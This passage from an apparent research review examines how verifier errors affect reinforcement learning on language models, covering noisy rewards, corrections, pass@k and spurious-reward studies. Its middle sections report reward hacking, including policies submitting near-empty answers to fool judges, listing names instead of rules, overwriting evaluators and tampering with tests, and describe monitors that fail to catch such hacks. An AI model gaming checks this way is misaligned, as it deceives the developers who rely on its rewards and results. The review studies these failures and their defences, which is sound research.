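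The experiments are consistent with this. With 10% of groups flipped, the best score during training was 0.891, compared with 0.900 without errors. Flipping 10% of individual rollouts instead gave 0.864, and flipping 10% of individual test results gave 0.854. J is 0.8 for the test results in all three cases, so J alone doesn't determine how much random errors lower the score. Each of the lower scores comes from only two runs.

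In the same paper, a 4-billion-parameter language model was not good enough to replace real tests as the verifier. When it judged the programs, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's rewards rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong programs relative to correct ones. This evidence is only suggestive because there was one run per judge.

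Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) had reached a similarly optimistic conclusion for mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the equation predicts only slower learning.

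*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) gives a pessimistic account of training on wrong reference answers. Rulin Shao and colleagues had earlier trained a model on answers that were supposedly all wrong, and found it nearly as good on MATH-500 as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang found that some of those answers were right, removed them, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

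These wrong answers came from the same base model, so the policy produced them often and was rewarded for them. Zhu and Kang found that the policy's average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers. They call this a confirmation loop, in which training strengthens mistakes the model already tended to make. The policy solved more problems than the base model with one attempt, but fewer with several. Completely random reference answers did more harm, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model.

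Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of noise. Flipping half of all verdicts at random makes J zero and leaves no information about correctness, whereas if half of the reference answers are wrong, the other half still give perfect verdicts. This is why 50% noise ruined training for Plesner and colleagues but lowered Zhu and Kang's MATH-500 score by only a little over 3 points. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang measured a drop of 1.5 points, well within the interval Plesner and colleagues give. Lv and colleagues measured a drop of 3.8 points at 40% noise, slightly more than Zhu and Kang found at 50%, but called the result robust.

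The papers disagree about how to judge such a loss. A loss of 3 or 4 points is small compared with the total improvement from training. But Zhu and Kang show that much of this improvement comes from learning the answer format, which doesn't require correct rewards, so the loss is a much larger share of the improvement that correct rewards add.

The kind of error explains the rest. Random flips can penalise a solution one time and reward it the next, so they partly cancel, but a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the problem comes up. Zhu and Kang confirmed the effect with human annotation errors in 600 tasks that require writing a database query. They corrected the annotations, which were faulty in more than half of the tasks, and trained five base models on both versions. Accuracy was 5 to 12 points lower after training on the original version than on the corrected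 one.

### Errors in a real test suite

Weak tests accept the same wrong program every time the policy writes it, so their errors are systematic. To measure the consequences, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, with five 400-step runs using the original tests and five using the extra tests from EvalPlus. Zhang preregistered the main analyses.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did almost no harm on new tasks, where the gap between the two policies was 0.2 points, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75. The new tasks were also scored with the extra tests, which should have favoured the policy trained on those tests, so the small gap is stronger evidence that the weak tests did little harm.

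This seems to be because the policy never learned to exploit the weak tests. False positives made up a steady share of rewarded programs from the first steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In the largest group of false positives, all 55 programs were different, and none showed signs of cheating.

These errors are also specific to individual tasks. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task won't help with the next, whereas "Certainly" works on any task. Gupta and Joshi place such errors between the other two kinds. The policy cannot trigger them at will, so they don't cause a sudden collapse, but they don't cancel out either. The harm can stay small, as it did here, or grow with the number of affected problems, as it did with the wrong reference answers.

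A developer can locate weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count closely predicted which tasks would produce false positives in training (rank correlation 0.80), but not how much harm the false positives would do.

Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, showed a similar overall gap. All three had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training. A stronger policy working on a large software project has more ways to find what the tests don't check.

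### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows T and F, some algebra can undo random errors on average. Replace each reward r with

(r − F) / (T − F)

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the reward is now 1.125 for an acceptance and −0.125 for a rejection. Correct solutions receive an average reward of 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and wrong ones receive 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

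In plain GRPO this replacement has no effect, because subtracting one constant from all rewards and dividing by another leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. If the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the replacement multiplies every advantage by 1/J. That compensates for the slower learning, but a higher learning rate would do the same.

Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed two corrections, backward and forward, that are based on known error rates. Egashira and colleagues report that correction recovered the accuracy lost to random errors in Cai and colleagues' experiments, and they too describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) derives a corrected objective for GRPO itself.

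How much a correction helps depends on how badly training goes without one. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, depending on the model. But those runs omitted GRPO's usual clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. So some of the loss that a correction would repair may come from the training setup.

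Corrections also need good estimates of the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues found that one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones on a calibration set. But the wrong solutions in that set were artificially corrupted, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Errors in the estimates matter most when J is close to zero, because the correction then divides by a very small number. Even with perfect estimates, the corrected rewards are right only on average, and the individual updates become very noisy.

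A more basic limitation is that a single pair of error rates cannot describe errors that differ between problems. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, for example, the correction treats every problem the same, because average rates can't be used to identify which problems are affected. When Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction with half of the reference answers wrong, it did no better than plain GRPO. Neither did four other changes to the algorithm, including DAPO's dynamic sampling.

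Errors that the policy can trigger are harder to correct for. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a false positive rate measured before training was out of date within about 50 steps. Measuring it again would require a second, more reliable verifier. Once nearly every solution earns the reward, rescaling the rewards cannot restore the distinction between correct and incorrect solutions.

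## Policies that exploit the verifier, and the remedies

Reward hacking means earning reward by satisfying the checker without doing the intended task. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, one carelessly written rule in the checker was enough to ruin a policy. A flaw in a real verifier becomes exploitable when the policy produces the triggering behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it and that behaviour earns more reward than doing the intended task.

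### When an error becomes exploitable

A long training run gives a policy many chances to find a flaw in the verifier. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million rollouts during training, so a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts would have occurred about 53 times. But the verifier can't reward a behaviour that the policy never produces, so a weak policy may train safely with a verifier that a stronger one would exploit.

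Whether training reinforces a trick depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the verifier accepts the trick 60% of the time and judges honest solutions perfectly. The trick gets less reward on average than honest work if the policy solves the problem 90% of the time, so training discourages it, but it gets twelve times as much if the policy solves the problem 5% of the time. GRPO widens this difference between easy and hard problems. If one of eight rollouts succeeds with the trick and the seven honest attempts fail, the trick gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with only +0.38 if six of the honest attempts also succeed.

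A policy can exploit a gap in what the verifier checks. With enough access, it can also alter the tests or the scoring program. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and Tang in which policies could overwrite their evaluator. Early attempts failed and the policies backed off, but later attempts succeeded, most easily where rewards were hard to earn honestly.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

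Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and language-model verifiers, first on fixed sets of answers and then as sources of reward. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o's judgments as ground truth, after confirming on 1,000 examples that it agreed closely with human annotators.

More than 99% of the answers that three common rule-based checkers accepted were correct. But on responses from a strong reasoning model, the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest dataset. These rejections were more common for stronger policies, because they solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

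The team then had language models review the answers that the rules had rejected. Rules and model together accepted about 3 points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and precision stayed above 98%. For training, the team ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with several such verifiers:

| Language model in the verifier | Correct answers it recovers | Precision on rejected answers | AIME 2024 after training | Reward hacking |
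|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Math-Verify only) | – | – | 15.3% | No |
| General reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | 49% | 68% | 20.4% | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned to verify | 62% | 73% | 17.8% | Yes |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 78% | 90% | 21.7% | No |

Fine-tuning made the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier a better classifier but less useful as a training reward. The run looked normal for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit answers with almost no content, or long stretches of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted both. The best checkpoint of this run averaged 55.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the general model. Judges in other studies have also accepted empty responses.

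Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers on 13 kinds of misleading answer. All the generative verifiers were vulnerable to some degree, and one accepted 77.9% of one kind of misleading answer. Fine-tuning had raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's error rate on another kind from 21.7% to 35.0%. Larger models did better, but not reliably. A general 72-billion-parameter model accepted 1.2% of the misleading answers on average, while a mathematics-specialised model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

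xVerify gives its verdict directly, so there is no written reasoning for a misleading answer to steer. It accepted at most 1.1% of any kind in the main results, and in training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend direct verdicts when a training run needs a model as verifier.

That advice is hard to reconcile with the evidence that verifiers are more accurate when they write out a check, and it rests on an uncontrolled comparison. xVerify also had different training data, and its result in training comes from a single run. Its robustness may come with more false negatives, since a larger xVerify model rejected many correct answers to university-level mathematics questions.

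### Training on step scores

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. With a reward model from the Skywork project, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

The 7-billion-parameter reward model from Zhang and colleagues, which had located errors well on ProcessBench, did even worse. The score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had reduced every response to one harmless introductory sentence. Tiwari and colleagues used this model to score each solution by its worst step, so a response with no mathematical claims had no wrong step to lower its score.

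To measure how much of the gain in the Skywork run came from style, the team had a language model rephrase the trained policy's responses to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. Wording therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but this doesn't show that reasoning improved, because accuracy had hardly changed.

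Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. This seems too strong for Zhang and colleagues' model, whose score fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in a question no longer matched the solution. The choice of problems also made exploitation very likely, because a policy that can solve almost none of its training problems has practically no way to raise its reward without exploiting the reward model.

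*VeriGate* tested the same reward model on easier problems, from GSM8K and MATH, with policies of two sizes. Its method, also called VeriGate, trains on the answer checker's verdicts and uses the step scores only when every attempt in a group fails.

| Policy | Benchmark | Answer checker | Step scores alone | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 71.1% | 31.2% | 72.1% |
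| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 39.8% | 14.2% | 41.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 61.7% | 61.0% | 62.3% |

Training on step scores alone ruined the smaller policy but barely affected the larger one, possibly because the larger policy could already earn high step scores by solving the problems. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

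Most of the protection comes from letting the answer checker decide whenever it can. Adding only that rule to the version with step scores brought the small policy's accuracy on GSM8K back to 71.0%. VeriGate's more elaborate way of assigning credit to steps adds little on these two benchmarks. The paper reports average improvements over plain GRPO of about 20% and 12% for the two policies, but these figures average relative gains on six benchmarks, some with very few problems. For the larger policy, solving one more of the 30 AIME problems counts as a 50% improvement. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6.

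The compromise also relies on the reward model where its scores are least reliable. Groups in which every attempt fails come from hard problems, and the paper's measurements show that step scores match correctness less well on harder datasets.

### A rule that checks too little

Even rule-based checkers can be exploited, despite their reputation for being hard to exploit. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give an example from logic in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each task describes some trains, says which of them go east, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the model's answer to the same trains and checks whether the resulting labels match the given ones. An answer therefore passes if it just lists the eastbound trains by name, without giving a rule.

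The team's remedy is to check each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. A real rule still works, because the red cars are still red, but a list of the old names fails. If an answer passes the original check but fails the renamed one, the model has listed names instead of giving a real rule.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never took the shortcut, whereas GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, took it repeatedly. Of 498 shortcuts, 458 were in the harder half of the difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. These results are consistent with the idea that models are more likely to take shortcuts when legitimate solutions rarely succeed, but the models differ in many ways besides RLVR.

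Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one base model with the Olmo 3 recipe, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the stricter score began to diverge partway through training, and the gap kept growing. Gupta and Joshi put the start of the divergence at about step 250 and the gap at 3.5 points on a ten-point scale by step 500. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak original checker caused the shortcut, at least for this kind of task.

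Some models wrote their lists in the form of a rule. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the models to conceal the shortcut. But the task asks for a rule, so they may have been following the required format.

### Where the habit comes from

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts of reward hacking. In one, RLVR tolerates false positives, and any hacking by the policy comes from its base model. In the other, reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, even when earlier training data contained only a trace of it.

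The main evidence on whether models inherit hacking from the examples they imitate comes from *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarise. In its environment, models could overwrite the test program. Before reinforcement learning, six models learned to imitate example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

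Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true performance levelled off. That proportion is close to the third that hacked with the imitation stage, so the evidence for inheritance comes more from the greater damage in the models that had seen the examples, and from the effect of cleaning the data. When the team kept only example solutions that had really solved the task, the inherited hacking disappeared. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, so selecting those outputs by whether they passed the tests can transfer the hacking to the new models.

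Frontier models also exploit graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark of tool use in which 13 such models had exploit rates between 0% and 22.3%. Helff and colleagues cite a June 2025 report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, in which models tampered with tests or scoring programs to get a passing score. Neither result shows whether the models learned to do this from imitation data or from reinforcement learning.

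### Testing the verifier before training

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors inside reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The evidence for the main remedies is uneven:

| Remedy | Tested in training on |
|---|---|
| Testing the verifier beforehand | No language model |
| Verifier that gives its verdict directly | One policy, mathematics |
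| Retraining a judge on its known failures | One pair of policy and judge |
| Renaming check | One base model, logic tasks |
| Step scores only when every attempt fails | Two policies, mathematics |
| Restricting access to tests and graders | Mostly evaluations, not training |
| Occasional use of an oracle | Arithmetic with planted errors |
| Correcting training with audits | Simplified decision problems |
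| Removing hacks from imitation data | A few models in one environment |

Flaws in a verifier are easiest to catch before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program generates many awkward inputs. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics answers, tool calls and short programs, along with stricter versions, and ran each pair on the same generated responses. Any response that the faulty checker accepts and the strict one rejects points to a specific repair.

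The faulty mathematics checker accepted 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. For programs, checking returned values instead of printed text lowered the share of wrong responses accepted from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests lowered it to zero. Both zero rates apply only to the generated cases, which Ray designed around known bugs.

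Ray also tried existing tools. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the wrong ones. Ray describes its lower acceptance rate, 40% against 50%, as a drawback of strictness, but the difference consists entirely of the ten wrong responses. A third tool, which validates tool calls, rejected all 80 wrong cases only because it couldn't parse any of them. A low false positive rate can therefore mean very little unless the tester also reports how many responses the checker could parse.

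Ray trained only small search programs that chose among fixed templates, not a language model. Evidence from real training suggests that tests run beforehand can either overstate or understate the risk of exploitation. The general model that Huang and colleagues used accepted about a quarter of the near-empty answers in their tests, but their policy never exploited this flaw. They suspect the policy was too weak to find it.

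Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to search for short texts that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The texts it found raised the small Skywork model's average score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92, but the search failed on the model from Zhang and colleagues. A policy trained on that second model's scores still found a way to get a perfect score within 100 steps. Advance testing can find flaws to repair, but passing the tests doesn't make a verifier safe to train on.

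### Repairing the judge and restricting access

Developers can retrain a judge on the inputs that fooled it. In a study by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi summarise, policies trained with an unmodified judge collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH. Retraining the judge prevented all eight collapses that the team had seen across two datasets. It also reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few of the original runs had extremely high counts. Another search then found new inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining evidently fixes known weaknesses but does not make the judge robust in general, so developers would have to repeat it as the policy changes.

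The obvious defence against tampering is to block the policy's access to the tests and the scoring program. In the tool-use benchmark, hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the success rate on the real tasks unchanged. That result comes from evaluating finished models, and a policy in training has far more attempts in which to find a way around the access controls. Such controls also don't fix gaps in the check itself, which the models that listed trains by name exploited without touching the checker.

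### Checking against the truth during training

A training record contains responses and verdicts, and an accepted response looks the same in the record whether the verifier was right or wrong about it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record gives no advantage in detecting incorrect responses that the verifier accepted. A rising reward is therefore not evidence of progress by itself. Detecting these errors requires information from outside the record, obtained by consulting an oracle or auditing a sample of the responses.

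If an expert examines 300 randomly chosen responses that the verifier accepted and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all accepted responses is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). But this result applies only to the policy at the time of the audit, and exploitation can become dominant within 50 to 100 training steps.

The simplest use of such checks is to plot the true reward beside the training reward. Huang and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o judge the responses to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint, and the two curves separated clearly when the hacking began. A developer can then stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint. Where no oracle is available, a second reward model can help detect hacking. In the *VeriGate* experiments, the policy trained on step scores alone scored 0.51 on the reward model used in its training and 0.03 on a different one, while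 the VeriGate policy scored 0.20 and 0.14.

The monitor can also fail. In one study of open-ended writing that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies learned to fool both the judge that provided their reward and the separate judge that the researchers used as the gold standard. Automatic detectors for coding agents do poorly on subtle cases. Comparing ten trajectories at once raised one detector's F1 score on synthetic hacks from 0.45 to 0.63, but the score stayed between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that involved the code's meaning rather than its form.

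Outside checks can also change the training itself. In the arithmetic experiments, preventing collapse required consulting an oracle so often that using human experts instead would be very expensive. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes a cheaper correction that uses audits of only some responses to adjust the training updates. It reduced hacking and improved correctness in contextual bandits, which are simple problems where each decision stands alone. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a language model.

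Wu and Tang tried to discourage hacking without an oracle. They found a direction in the policy's internal activations that tracks hacking, and lowered the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the share of rollouts with hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the success rate on LeetCode programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing that direction only when the trained model generated answers left the hacking rate at 72.3%.

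## What the reported gains measure

A policy can score higher after training on a verifier's rewards for reasons other than correct verdicts. Training may have made it more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, or taught it to write answers in a form the grader can read. Researchers have tested these possibilities by giving the model many attempts at each problem before this training, by replacing the verdicts with random ones, and by having the model grade its own answers.

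### Many attempts by the untrained model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to ask whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 5% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero:

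| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 47% | 64% | 98% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but the base model has overtaken it by eight attempts because the base model still solves B occasionally and the trained model never does.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. The choice of algorithm made little difference among the six they compared, which included PPO, GRPO and DAPO. With each, the base model's pass@256 on new problems of the same kind stayed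 about 43 points above the trained model's pass@1.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* concludes that RLVR makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems it can solve. Imitating a stronger model can raise that limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, so comparing pass@k can detect a real expansion in the problems a model can solve. The further claim that every reasoning path of an RLVR-trained model already exists in the base model has weaker support. It rests partly on a check that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, which covered only two AIME problems.

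A narrower policy is a loss for a developer who can sample 256 solutions and use a proof checker to find the one that is correct. But making occasional successes reliable is most of what training could usefully do for a user who asks once and has no checker.

### Lucky answers

Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random would give the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Pass@k with a large k can therefore credit a model with problems it can't solve.

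To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model for 4 of 6. These results are evidence against pure guessing, but the samples are very small.

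Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if one of the K solutions has both the right answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution three times. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version the DAPO team had trained from it.

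The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning was also checked, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The effect was weaker on MATH-500 and a set of easier competition problems. There was no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the DAPO training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

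The result depends on the judge model, whose instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. This could count against a base model that writes tersely. Wen and colleagues inspected doubtful cases by hand and agreed with the rejections they describe. In one, the base model treated a rhombus as a square and still got the right answer, 480. This shows that lucky answers occur, but the size of the gap still depends on a single model's verdicts.

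Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more common on average, even when the reward checks only the answer. They treat the answer check as an imperfect test of the reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time, the test has a Youden's index of 0.8. The proof applies to problems where the policy already reasons correctly some of the time, so it is compatible with the view that training only concentrates existing ability.

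It also doesn't show how far the improvement goes. In the team's run with DAPO's method, the policy got most of its training problems right nearly every time after 400 steps, but on the median problem only about 70% of the right answers had sound reasoning. By then every attempt earned the same reward, so training had no way to correct the flawed reasoning behind the others.

### Programming and longer training

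Programming is a cleaner test because a model can't pass a good test suite by guessing, but the evidence still conflicts. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained models on programming benchmarks too. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a higher pass@k than its starting model, up to 1,024 attempts, on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1 gave the same result, and its lead at large k came entirely from medium and hard problems. Both models started from one that already imitated DeepSeek-R1. In mathematics, Skywork's training of the same starting model mainly improved pass@1, even when the reasoning was checked.

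The team behind ProRL, a 2025 project on longer training, suggested that the disagreement may arise partly because many early runs were short and covered a single domain. According to Wen and colleagues, the team found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also acknowledged some loss of pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is plausible because plain GRPO learns nothing from a problem the policy never solves, and practice on easier problems could produce the first success.

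Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, add that a base model's accuracy does little to predict how much training can achieve. They compared two checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of the open model OLMo 2. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

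Even the jump to 55% does not necessarily mean a new ability. A model with a 3.5% chance of solving each problem would solve 90% of them at least once in 64 attempts. For short-answer mathematics, concentration seems to explain most of the gain in the runs studied so far. The best evidence for a gain beyond concentration comes from two 7-billion-parameter models in competition programming.

### Rewards from a coin toss

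A more direct way to find out what correct verdicts contribute is to take them away. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under several different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. These are the gains in percentage points:

| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
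| The majority answer of 64 samples from the untrained model | +27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

A coin toss has a Youden's index of zero, so the equation for random errors predicts no learning on average. Yet it produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. (The wrong answers are less surprising, since Zhu and Kang later found that some of them were right.)

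OLMo 2 improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with meaningless ones. Even for Qwen, meaningless rewards had only a weak effect on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Correct rewards clearly did better there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one problem on a 30-problem test.

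### Clipping, contamination or a strong model

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not establish what caused the gains. The February 2026 version attributes them to the clipping in GRPO. With limits of 20% in each direction, a token with a probability of 90% cannot reach its upper limit of 108%, but downward updates stop at 72%. Random updates therefore make likely tokens slightly more likely, reinforcing the model's existing tendencies.

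In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency is to write Python code in its reasoning without running it. The untrained model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and was right in 60.9% of those, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with meaningless rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 90%. But if accuracy within each group had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised overall accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The other 10 points of the coin-toss gain must have come from something else.

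Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They agree that clipping under random rewards makes the model's output less varied, but find that less variety isn't enough to improve accuracy. Gupta and Joshi add that, by the same paper's analysis, the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal. Chen, Li and colleagues instead attribute the gains to the strength of the model. A model that is usually right produces few wrong solutions that could be rewarded at random, so random rewards do less damage. On its own, this is a better explanation of why a strong model withstands random rewards than of why it improves with them, because the random penalties also fall mostly on correct solutions.

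Contamination, the third explanation, means that test problems were in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Wu and colleagues that showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If a model has memorised a problem, almost any further training might be enough to make it recall the answer.

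Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues obtained gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared the last checkpoint of OLMo 2's pretraining with one saved shortly afterwards, early in mid-training, a stage that uses more selective and task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of solutions, and both then trained on each set with identical random rewards:

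| Solutions written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same solutions and rewards, so the quality of the solutions can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to ability the model has but doesn't yet use.

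The gap between the average and the best run matters at least as much. One run reached 80%, but the average gain in that group was 4.5 points. Random rewards push each run in a random direction, and a few happen to end with high accuracy. Identifying those runs requires testing them on problems with known answers, which supplies the information about correctness that the rewards lacked.

In another experiment, the team replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a later checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%. Training on random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so the model presumably picked up a habit, such as reasoning before it answers or giving the answer in the requested form.

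Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. The team usually writes "%" for percentage points, so the increase is probably 19.4 points, almost as much as the gain from training with coin-toss rewards.

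Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a related problem when they examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below those published by the model's developers or in standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when evaluated correctly. Wrong output formats, short length limits and poor answer extraction can lower a starting score, and training then appears to improve reasoning when it mainly fixes the format.

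These explanations can all be partly true. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping. But contamination and prompt sensitivity are well documented for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, so a gain there is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier.

### Rewards the model gives itself

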